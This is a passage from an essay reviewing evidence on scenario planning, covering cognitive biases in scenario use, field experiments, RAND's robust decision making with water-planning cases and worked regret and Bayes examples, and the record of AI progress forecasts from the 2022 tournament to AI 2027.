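Asking for counts instead of percentages can prevent much of the error. In another experiment, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure, even though it is part of the first. When Tversky and Kahneman asked other students how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made the mistake. The rate fell to 11% among students who also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. A planner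 could try something similar by asking managers to imagine 100 futures and count those in which an outcome happens by any route, before they read a story about one route. But the method may not work as well for forecasts, because it's much easier to picture 100 men than 100 versions of next year's diplomacy.

### People barely notice what a list leaves out

Scenario sets are meant to keep readers from relying on one story by offering several. This works only if readers know roughly how much the set leaves out, and an experiment about cars suggests they don't.

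A *fault tree* is a branching list of the ways a system can fail. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), used one that listed reasons a car might not start. Its seven main branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases in which a car failed to start and divided them among the branches.

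Some students saw a tree with three branches missing, so they should have assigned the cases from those branches to "all other problems". For example, students with the full tree attributed 39% of cases to the starting system, the ignition or vandalism, and 8% to other problems. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed about 47% to other problems.

| Branches removed | Share that "all other problems" should have received | Share it received |
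|---|---|---|
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 47% | 14% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61% | 23% |

Experienced mechanics did better than students, but even they raised their estimate for the last category only about half as much as they should have.

Failing to notice a gap in a list is very weak evidence that the list is complete. The students had an "everything else" category in front of them and still used it too little. A company that reads four convincing scenarios may similarly give all other futures a 10 or 15% chance when the right figure is closer to half. Past exercises are a better guide than a feeling of completeness. None of Kahn and Wiener's eight political variations was about oil, and every British energy scenario in one large review still had coal power in 2022. A planner could count how often the outcome fell outside comparable sets of scenarios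 and use that share as a starting estimate.

Researchers have proposed several reasons for the error. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to separate three of them:

- **Availability:** people give too little weight to causes that do not come to mind.
- **Ambiguity:** people are unsure where a cause belongs, so they may put a faulty starter motor under "battery" when its own branch is missing.
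- **Credibility:** people assume that whoever drew up the list included all the main causes.

Planners need to know which explanation is right because each has a different remedy. If people fail to think of other causes, asking them to name some before they see the list should help. If they trust the list's author too much, the author could tell them how often similar lists have missed the outcome. Writers of long-range scenarios have often missed important things, though trusting them would be reasonable if they rarely did.

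The car experiment is also an imperfect model of forecasting, because Fischhoff and colleagues knew which branches they had removed, whereas nobody has a full tree of what could happen over the next thirty years. Omissions are therefore probably harder to notice in long-range planning, since readers can't fill the gaps from memory.

### Tetlock's experts and the 158% future

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people attributed more failures to a branch when it appeared as two branches. Philip Tetlock's long-range forecasts of nuclear weapons and borders had used plain probabilities. When he tried scenario exercises on political experts, he met the same problem, as he reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

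The experts imagined many ways that Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they must when exactly one outcome will occur. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%, according to the economist Bryan Caplan in *Mind Wide Open* (2006). Each story had become more believable, and the experts had not lowered the probabilities of the other outcomes to compensate.

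Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt their own conclusions. Foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of his book, but the scenario exercises affected them more. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, reports that the effect was also larger for specialists than for experts judging an unfamiliar subject, and larger for stories of change than for stories in which things stay the same. Foxes who specialised in the subject were therefore the most affected. Hedgehogs' judgement suffered much less because they dismissed stories that did not fit their theories.

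The error can persist even after experts learn that their totals are impossible. Once told, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the proportions they had reached during the exercise. Suppose, for example, that a fox starts with a 20% chance that Canada will break up and an 80% chance that it will not. The exercise then leads the fox to give 15% to each of four stories about a break-up, and 98% in total to the futures in which Canada survives. These add up to 158%. Dividing every figure by 1.58 brings the total back to 100%, but the chance of a break-up is now 38%, nearly twice the original estimate, even though nothing has happened in Canada to justify the increase.

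The exercises also led people to give higher probabilities to events that did not happen, although LeCompte says there is limited evidence that they reduced accuracy. That evidence comes from two subjects, and one of them, Canada, was a close call, since Quebec's voters rejected independence by only 50.6% to 49.4% in 1995. An exercise that makes change seem more likely will reduce accuracy when little changes, but it might have helped experts on the Soviet Union in the late 1980s. The impossible totals are firmer evidence of a problem, because they are wrong whatever happens.

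Scenarios were better at correcting *hindsight bias*, the tendency to remember having expected what later happened. Both foxes and hedgehogs recalled their earlier forecasts more accurately after they reviewed the possibilities that had existed at the time. But when these experts imagined alternative histories in detail, the probabilities they assigned again added up to far more than 100%.

Tetlock and colleagues later taught some forecasters to write scenarios without making these mistakes. In a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015, they gave participants less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario course taught people to imagine more futures and consider the best and worst cases, but also to make their probabilities add up to 100% and to avoid predicting too much change. *Better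 forecasting* says there is limited evidence that teaching people about their biases improves decisions, and calls the tournament's training a rare exception. Most of the questions concerned events within about a year, so the tournament can't show whether the same training would help with a technology thirty years away. Still, it suggests that forecasters should work on scenarios and probabilities together.

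### Do scenarios make people less sure of themselves?

Consultants often recommend scenarios to correct overconfidence. Two experiments with students had opposite results, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014).

| | Schoemaker (1993) | Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | MBA students | Undergraduate psychology students |
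| Forecasts | Business figures on a subject they chose, such as profit margin or market share | Social figures five decades ahead, such as world population or Chicago's murder rate |
| Comparison | The same students before and after | Students who used no scenarios |
| Result | Wider ranges around their forecasts, meaning less confidence | Higher stated confidence |

Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the control group or the students' familiarity with the subject could explain the difference. The measures also differed, so the two results need not conflict. Someone can widen a range from 10–12% to 5–20% and feel more confident that the answer lies inside it. Neither result shows whether the students became better calibrated, because becoming more or less sure could be an improvement, depending on whether a student was underconfident or overconfident to begin with.

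Phadnis and colleagues found only one other experiment on scenarios and managerial judgment, also with students. Meissner and Wulf (2013) reported that scenarios reduced *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. The students also rated their decisions as better, but people who have spent hours on an exercise may rate its results highly whether or not it helped.

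### A test with transport planners

To find out whether scenarios affect practitioners, Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops at American transport agencies. The agencies invited people for their knowledge of the region, including freight company executives, government planners and academics. The participants judged investments such as roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon, and knew that the agency would consider their views.

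1. A few days before the workshop, each expert filled in a questionnaire about the investments.
2. The researchers assigned each expert at random to one of three or four scenarios, while keeping a similar mix of professions in each group.
3. At the workshop, each group watched a video about its scenario and discussed what the region would need. Each member then divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed between one and three as wasteful.
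4. The experts filled in the questionnaire again.
5. After lunch they saw all the scenarios, compared the groups' conclusions and answered once more.

In the questionnaires at a state transport department and an ocean port, experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. At a federal agency, the experts chose between four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The least flexible strategy was to build specific projects, and the most flexible was to set aside money without choosing projects yet.

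| Measure | Before | After all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| State department: judgments held with the highest certainty | 46% | 46% |
| State department: recommendations against investing | 20% | 27% |
| Port: average confidence | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| Federal agency: least flexible strategy | 65% | 50% |
| Federal agency: second most flexible strategy | 12% | 23% |
| Federal agency: most flexible strategy | 7% | 11% |

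At the state department, 55% of individual judgments changed in either the recommendation or the degree of confidence, and at the port 69% did. Average confidence hardly moved, because the changes in confidence largely cancelled out. If the experts were overconfident to begin with, the scenarios did not correct that across the group. Nobody knows whether they were, because they were judging investments rather than making forecasts that someone could check.

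Reading and discussing a single scenario moved people towards investments that suited it. At the port, when a group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the experts' changed judgments were more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgments. When the group had found an investment wasteful, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. The experts' own votes helped decide which investments counted as useful or wasteful, so some of this pattern may only reflect people giving consistent answers within the same morning.

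If the effect is real, it should worry anyone who shows managers one scenario at a time. The experts studied a randomly assigned scenario and learned nothing new about which future was more likely, yet their advice about what to build over the next 30 years shifted towards that scenario.

After one scenario, the experts who had been most certain at the start changed only about 36% of their judgments, at both the state department and the port, while less certain experts changed roughly 70% or more. Part of that gap is built into the measure, because someone who is already certain cannot become more so. The rest is a problem for planners, who most want to reach the managers who are surest of their views.

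The move towards flexible strategies is the result most favourable to scenarios. Someone who takes several futures seriously has good reason to keep options open, and the least flexible strategy lost about a quarter of its support. But the questionnaire identified which strategies were more flexible, so after a day of discussing uncertainty, some experts may have guessed what answer the organisers hoped for. The statistical test also treated 351 recommendations as independent, although they came from only 27 people. Nor is the flexible strategy always better. If a region badly needs a bridge, setting money aside for later may be the worse choice in every scenario. The study didn't measure which choice would have worked out better.

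The study also had no control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice. Even without a scenario, some people would have changed their answers between questionnaires, especially on a seven-point confidence scale, and others might have changed them after any day of discussion with colleagues. The random assignment is good evidence that a scenario's content matters, but the study can't show that scenarios work better than an ordinary meeting.

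### The European Environment Agency's review

Studies of scenarios in real organisations could fill some of these gaps. For the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), researchers at RAND and RAND Europe reviewed 52 pieces of research on how scenarios work and found "little compelling evidence to support the significant claims often made" for them. They still thought scenarios could help organisations make plans that hold up in different futures.

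The reviewers found only one empirical study of how scenario use affected an organisation's performance. Phelps and colleagues (2001) found that companies using scenarios in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, had higher profits and returns on capital. But profitable companies can also better afford planners, so this correlation could appear even if scenarios had no effect.

The evidence on learning was somewhat better. After workshops at a Californian water agency, managers and others with a stake in its decisions understood the challenges of climate change better and had changed their views on how to respond. Participants in another project thought they had become better at strategic conversation. These are real benefits if they last, though the second was self-assessed.

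Other studies showed how scenario exercises can fail. Managers may reject a scenario that describes a threat they have no way of meeting, even though they may need that warning most. At a Dutch planning institute, a team used a common method in which two major uncertainties form the axes of a chart and its four corners become the scenarios. The team's members understood the axes in three contradictory ways, never agreed on one and published several reports that used them differently, which would have made it hard for readers to learn what the scenarios meant.

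The review also suggests that omissions like those in the car experiment are common in practice. A US commission on national security found that 20 earlier scenario studies mostly extended current concerns. In another comparison, half of the 22 scenario exercises included a sudden break with the past, but none of the exercises based on computer models did. Writers who require every scenario to be consistent may remove surprises that look impossible. Their readers, like the students with the shortened fault tree, are then unlikely to notice what is missing.

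A computer can search for combinations of events that a workshop would miss. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes the evidence that scenario planning counters biases as mixed, and presents a program that generates every outcome its rules allow within a fixed number of events. Starting from relations between six countries in January 2021, the program produced eight scenarios, and across them five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. Those five included all three pairs that actually went to war in the next five years. A random choice of five pairs would have included all three only about 2% of the time.

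However, the researchers built the program after the wars had begun, and any informed observer in 2021 would have beaten a random choice. The program can also find only outcomes that its rules allow. In a second test, on shipping, it covered the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024. Automation can help people overlook fewer combinations, but they still have to think of the elements to combine.

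### How to test whether scenarios widen attention

Defenders of scenario planning can accept most of these findings and reply that scenarios are meant to make people notice more. A manager who has imagined an oil embargo may recognise one sooner, even if the exercise distorted their estimate of its probability. Tversky and Kahneman agreed that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but warned against using them as the main way to judge how likely it was.

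The reply is plausible, and noticing a danger that nobody had considered may be worth a distorted probability. But the fault-tree study suggests that scenarios may draw attention to the possibilities they describe without making people more alert to others. A manager with three detailed scenarios in mind might notice signs of those three sooner and signs of a fourth later. Experiments on probability or confidence cannot distinguish these effects.

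Researchers could test the effect of scenarios directly by randomly assigning planners to three groups. One group would work with a scenario set, another would work with a plain list of the same uncertainties, and the third would spend the same time in ordinary discussion. All three would then plan for a disguised company from the past, so that only the researchers would know its later history. The researchers would leave one important development out of both the scenarios and the list, and give everyone the news of the following years a little at a time.

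If scenarios widen people's attention, the scenario group should notice the missing development sooner than the others and change its plan in time. If scenarios only direct attention to the events they describe, that group should do better on similar events but no better, or worse, on the missing development. Each plan's regret would show how much the delay worsened its outcome. This would also test Vecchiato's claim that scenarios helped Shell's managers in Russia react to events the scenarios had not included.

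Phadnis and colleagues suggest also recording the reasons people give for their choices. After seeing four scenarios, a planner may recommend the same port but now know what would make it a mistake. Asking only about the choice would miss that improvement. Phadnis and colleagues also point out that companies such as Shell use scenarios repeatedly, so a one-day exercise may show a smaller or larger effect than repeated use would. To test this, some of the groups would have to keep using their method for several years, with the measures of success fixed before they began.

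## RAND's method for choosing a plan across many futures

RAND researchers Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) set out a method called *robust decision making* in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Planners start with a plan and use a computer to look for futures in which it fails, whereas people in the experiments on judgement read scenarios before judging plans. The planners don't have to predict what will happen or agree on probabilities first. They want a *robust* plan, meaning one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if another plan would do better in the future they think most likely.

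### A small example

Suppose a company is preparing for a new technology that could spread slowly, at a medium pace or fast. Its forecasters expect the medium pace. The table shows what three plans would yield in each future, in millions of dollars, with each plan's regret in brackets.

| Plan | Slow | Medium | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the medium forecast | 4 (1) | 10 (0) | 0 (9) | 9 |
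| Hedged | 5 (0) | 7 (3) | 6 (3) | 3 |
| Tuned to fast change | 1 (4) | 4 (6) | 9 (0) | 6 |

In the fast future, for example, the best plan yields 9 and the forecast-tuned plan yields 0, so the forecast-tuned plan has a regret of 9. The statistician L. J. Savage described a rule for such cases called *minimax regret*, under which the planner chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest, in this case the hedged plan.

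A company that trusts its forecast enough should still ignore the rule. Let *p* be the probability of the medium future, and split the rest evenly between slow and fast. The average yields are:

Forecast-tuned plan: 10*p* + (4 + 0) × (1 − *p*) ÷ 2 = 2 + 8*p*

Hedged plan: 7*p* + (5 + 6) × (1 − *p*) ÷ 2 = 5.5 + 1.5*p*

The forecast-tuned plan does better when 6.5*p* is greater than 3.5, or when the medium future is more than about 54% likely. Two managers who put that likelihood at 30% and 50% can therefore disagree about the future and still agree on the hedged plan. If they put it at 50% and 60%, their estimates favor different plans, and they can focus their discussion on whether the likelihood is above about 54%.

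The threshold also depends on the even split between the slow and fast futures. It drops to 25% if the slow future is the only alternative to the medium one, and rises to 67% if the fast future is.

### Looking for the futures that break a plan

Real problems have far more than three futures, so Lempert and colleagues use a computer model. The work goes roughly as follows.

1. Planners list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they can't control and the ways different people would judge the results. They build a model that connects these.
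2. They propose a plan and run it, along with its rivals, through hundreds or thousands of futures.
3. They search for futures in which the plan has high regret, and work out what those futures have in common.
4. They revise the plan, often by adding a rule for changing course later, and repeat the search.
5. When they run out of improvements or time, they work out how likely the remaining failures would have to be to justify a different plan.

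Scenarios come out at the end of this process, as short descriptions of the conditions that break the plan. A conventional scenario writer has to guess at the start which uncertainties matter most. (Lempert and colleagues themselves use "scenario" for any single future combined with a single plan. The newer sense comes from later applications.)

RAND researchers demonstrated the method on the global environment, asking how hard governments should push to reduce pollution per unit of economic output. They used Wonderland, a simple model of the twenty-first century that divides the world into a rich North and a poorer South.

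One plan, Slight Speed-Up, sped up that reduction by one percentage point a year. It did well in three futures modelled on the published scenarios of the Global Scenario Group, an international group of scholars, but failed badly when the researchers slightly changed the assumptions about growth and pollution. Anyone who had tested it against only those three futures would have approved it. This is a good argument for testing plans against many futures, although Lempert and colleagues acknowledged that Wonderland was too simple to guide real policy.

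All 16 plans with a fixed level of effort failed in some futures. Weak plans did too little when growth outran improvements in technology, and strong plans wasted money when the problem would have gone away without them. The researchers then tried setting a target and having governments adjust their policies each year to meet it. The computer found a future in which cleaner growth in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past, and meeting the target wrecked the Southern economy. So the researchers added a cap, which relaxed the target whenever its cost passed 1% of output, and called this plan Safety Valve.

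Safety Valve had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 futures, and in those a plan with strict targets did best on average. Lempert and colleagues calculated that governments should prefer the strict plan only if they thought each of the 51 futures was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. That would give the 51 a combined probability of just under 19%, compared with about 2% if all the futures were equally likely.

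The researchers also asked RAND colleagues for surprises that might defeat the plan. The colleagues suggested a technological breakthrough, a global epidemic and a generation that cared nothing for the natural world. Allowing for the breakthrough lowered the threshold from nearly ten times as likely to five times as likely, or a combined probability of about 12%.

### A water plan in southern California

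The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. Its 2005 plan relied on pumping 75% more groundwater and recycling over six times as much wastewater by 2025, but it assumed the climate would not change. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how researchers tested the plan.

RAND researchers combined projections from 21 climate models with uncertainties about costs, building, groundwater and imported water. They then tested the water agency's plan in 200 futures with declining rain and snow. They counted the plan as failing in a future if supplying water and covering shortages cost more than $3.75 billion over 35 years, about 20% above what the agency expected. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures.

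High costs were likely when precipitation fell sharply, climate change cut heavily into imported supplies, and less water seeped naturally into the local groundwater basin, all at the same time. This combination is a scenario in the newer sense. The agency can watch for these conditions, whereas a general story about a dry future would not have shown that all three had to coincide.

The researchers then changed the plan so that, in one version, the agency would monitor its reserve, the gap between available supply and demand. If the reserve's five-year average fell too low, the agency would save more water and capture more storm runoff. This rule alone reduced the failures from nearly 120 to about 30. Making all the proposed improvements from the start eliminated almost all the failures, though it might use up staff time and political goodwill.

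The researchers tested only drier futures, so the 60% figure is not the original plan's probability of failing. It is also unclear how much the results changed what the agency did. RAND says the agency used them to explain to its partners why it should act more boldly, but does not report that the agency formally amended the plan. The agency also expected many local supplies to become cheaper than imported water, which was a good reason to develop them early regardless of how the climate changed.

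Larger agencies have since adopted similar methods. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* says that the district, which imports water for much of the region, has tested its long-term plans this way since 2010. *Developing Key Indicators for Adaptive Water Planning* describes how planners ran the 2010 plan through many thousands of cases.

The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the main dams on the Colorado River, began exploring the approach in a 2012 study, according to *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022). The 2012 study found that supplies in the lower basin were vulnerable if the river's average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.)

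The river's operating rules were due to expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) compares possible replacements by the range of conditions in which each met its goals and the river flows that would make it fail. For the final study, analysts ran each option through 400 sequences of flows, according to RiverWare (2026).

In August 2026, with the two main reservoirs at record lows, the Interior Department (2026) adopted a ten-year framework but set detailed rules only for 2027 and 2028. Robust decision making tends to favour adjustable plans like this one. But the department could have reached the same conclusion without 400 simulations, since the reason it gave was that it needed flexibility to respond to the drought and to voluntary action by the states.

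### What the model leaves out

A plan can pass every test because the model can't produce the future in which the plan would fail. If the company's model in the small example left out the fast future, the largest regrets would be 1, 3 and 6, and the forecast-tuned plan would look like the safest choice.

Lempert and colleagues, for example, considered using International Futures, a detailed and respected model of 162 countries, but it assumes that markets will keep working throughout the century. It therefore can't produce the social collapse in one of the Global Scenario Group's scenarios, or show whether a policy would prevent it. Running the model more times would not help, as with the energy models that underestimated solar power.

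Lempert and colleagues' remedies are to keep doubtful futures in the set, use several models and invite critics to propose surprises. These are sensible, but they work only for surprises that somebody can imagine and a programmer can represent in a model. They conceded that, with more time, their own panel could probably have found surprises that did more damage to the Safety Valve strategy.

### Weights that nobody stated

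Planners who use minimax regret don't need probabilities, but they can end up acting as if an unlikely future were almost certain. In the small example, the rule selects the hedged plan even if the medium future is 95% likely. The company would then give up about $2.7 million on average to protect itself against a fast future that is 2.5% likely. That may be right if a bad result would bankrupt the company, but its managers should know they are making this trade.

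Oddly, the choice between two plans can also depend on whether a third, worse by the same rule, is available. Suppose someone proposes a reckless plan that yields 0, 17 and −2. Its largest regret is 11, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But the hedged plan now falls 10 short of the best result in the medium future, while the forecast-tuned plan's largest regret is still 9. Someone following the rule would therefore switch from the hedged plan to the forecast-tuned plan, although neither plan's yields have changed.

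Lempert and colleagues knew that minimax regret could produce unreasonable results and give too much weight to unlikely disasters, so they use a looser standard, low regret in most futures, and state how likely the failures would have to be. This is an improvement, but it brings in other weights. Their calculation treats all 51 failures as equally likely, and the number of failures depends on the range the researchers chose for each uncertainty. A wider range of costs would have changed the share of failures without any new evidence. Readers of the IPCC's emissions scenarios had a similar problem, because the implied odds depended on how they grouped the scenarios.

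Thresholds are therefore more useful than counts of failures, because readers can mistake a count such as "this plan fails in 2% of our futures" for a probability. A threshold such as "the other plan is better if the medium future is more than 54% likely" makes it clear that someone still has to judge how likely that future is.

### Linking scenarios to forecasting questions

That judgement should change as news arrives. Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) proposed a way to update it in *A Better Crystal Ball*, first published in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2020. As in the RAND and Metaculus project, forecasters put probabilities on precise short-range questions drawn from the scenarios. The most useful questions are about events that would be more likely in one scenario than in another. According to Good Judgment's *A Better Crystal Ball*, they hoped to give policymakers a range of futures and "regular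 updates as to which one is likely to emerge".

The company in the small example could ask whether sales of the technology will double next year. Suppose its planners give the slow, medium and fast futures probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. They think sales have a 10% chance of doubling in the slow future, 40% in the medium one and 80% in the fast one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives these results:

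| | Slow | Medium | Fast | Forecast-tuned plan, average | Hedged plan, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 25% | 50% | 25% | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| If sales double | 6% | 47% | 47% | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| If they don't | 39% | 52% | 9% | 6.8 | 6.1 |

If sales don't double, the company should switch to the forecast-tuned plan. In that case, the medium future is only slightly more likely than before, but the fast future, in which that plan yields nothing, is much less likely. If the company can wait a year at no cost, it gains about 0.4 on average by choosing after it knows whether sales have doubled.

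The forecasts can help before then. The planners' figures imply a 42.5% chance that sales will double. If good forecasters put that chance at 70%, the planners have probably given the fast future too little weight.

The 10%, 40% and 80% are the difficult part. Forecasters can build a record on whether sales double, but someone still has to judge how likely doubling is in each scenario. If the chance were 40% in all three, even a perfect forecast would not help identify which path the world was on. Some paths also look alike for decades before they separate, as the model runs in *The Limits to Growth* do.

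CSET's *Future Indices* quotes a warning from Tetlock, Scoblic and the psychologist Barbara Mellers that questions specific enough to settle can't be "big" ones. Planners therefore need several questions for each scenario, and must avoid counting the same evidence twice when the answers are correlated.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies security and technology, came closest to trying to combine scenarios with forecasts. In its Foretell pilot, a crowd of forecasters put probabilities on short-range questions connected to larger scenarios for technology and security. Such a pilot can show whether people can write and answer these questions. To test whether the combination improves decisions, researchers would have to compare people who used both with people who had only the scenarios or only the forecasts. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

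Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) reported that researchers hoped the approach would make governments and companies less likely to be caught off guard by rare events. Tetlock's forecasting tournaments did not test whether answers to short-range questions reveal which long-range scenario is unfolding. An independent test would be especially useful because Good Judgment, which Tetlock co-founded, promotes the idea alongside the forecasts and training it sells.

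## AI forecasts with dates: the 2022 tournament and AI 2027

Updating scenarios with short-range questions, as Scoblic and Tetlock proposed, works only if people can give sensible probabilities for those questions. Two recent exercises give some idea of how well people can do this for artificial intelligence. In a 2022 tournament, 169 people gave probabilities on narrow questions. In *AI 2027*, published in 2025, five writers told a single detailed story with dates. Some of the forecasts that people can now check already have large errors, even though they looked only a few years ahead, because AI changed so quickly.

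### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), the participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions. They answered 172 questions on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some questions could be settled within a few years, while others asked about catastrophes by 2100. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for their own accuracy and for arguments that improved others' forecasts.

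By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four results in AI.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The actual top score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
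| The actual top score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The actual top score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Their average logarithmic score on these four results is −2.60, compared with −1.55 for the experts. If the four questions were independent, the experts would have given all four results together about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. But large language models produced all four results, so this was closer to one surprise than to four, and it is only weak evidence that the experts would also forecast a different technology more accurately.

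Neither group ruled anything out. A point prediction of "no gold medal by 2025" would have been wrong, whereas readers given a 2.3% chance at least knew a gold medal was possible. Few planners would have prepared for something that unlikely, though.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, although they had underestimated it in AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better score on AI may therefore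 be partly due to a general expectation of rapid change. However, the AI experts and the climate experts were different people, so the two results may have separate explanations.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both did much better than educated members of the public but did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate but still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, both of which favour simple rules. A trend line helps much less with questions such as when an AI will first win a gold medal.

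The institute had also hoped to learn whether accurate short-range forecasters held different views about long-range risks. The correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero, so the results so far don't show who is right about the more distant questions. More questions can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

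### What AI researchers expected

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its main question is when unaided machines will be able to outperform humans at every task. The table gives the year by which the chance of this reached 50% in the combined answers.

| Survey | Respondents | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
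| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported that the expected year hardly changed between the first two surveys. About a year later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the expected year was more than a decade earlier. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the 2024 survey with the words "sooner than we thought".

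The direction of these changes is more trustworthy than any of the years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 2023 survey's median date for the full automation of all occupations was 2116, 69 years later than its median for machines that outperform people at every task. The two questions are close in meaning, so most researchers probably had no settled view of either date. Even for a single definition, changing how the question was framed could move the answer by 10 to 15 years. But the median for full automation had also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey.

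At least one of the survey's shorter-range questions can now be answered. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in December 2024 the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier, and Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given a result of this kind only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. When he did so in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

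The Forecasting Research Institute now runs LEAP, a panel of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, and asks them questions roughly once a month. Todd is a member and has compared some of the forecasts with results. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. It reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but the score had reached 94% by September.

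Forecasters were too cautious on some questions, but not all. Most of them expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees there has been none. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a separate survey, in which respondents expected the best 2025 score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified to be 88%. It was 81%. The test results and revenues that Todd discusses are only some of the things people forecast, so the average error can't be calculated from them. Still, the biggest misses were about mathematics, and they were all in the same direction.

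### Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* as a blog post in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It told one story, year by year from 2022, in which companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars training AI models, chatbots became popular and propagandists used the technology. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project.

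Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date on Kokotajlo's post might take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". Alexander was Kokotajlo's colleague by then, but the post's errors fit that description fairly well. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict exports of AI chips to China in 2024, but it did so in October 2022. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already outscoring most human players in late 2022. Both developments came two or three years earlier than he expected, which is a large error on a five-year horizon.

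Kokotajlo had meant to continue his 2021 story until AI matched people at everything, but he stopped at 2026 because he "chickened out", as he recalled in a post announcing *AI 2027*. As with Wells, people remember the 2021 story partly because so much of it came true, and few have looked for the AI stories from that year that failed.

### How five authors built AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to make *AI 2027* as concrete and quantitative as possible. They extended trends, held wargames and asked experts for comments. They wrote about the period up to mid-2025 first, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and repeated the process.

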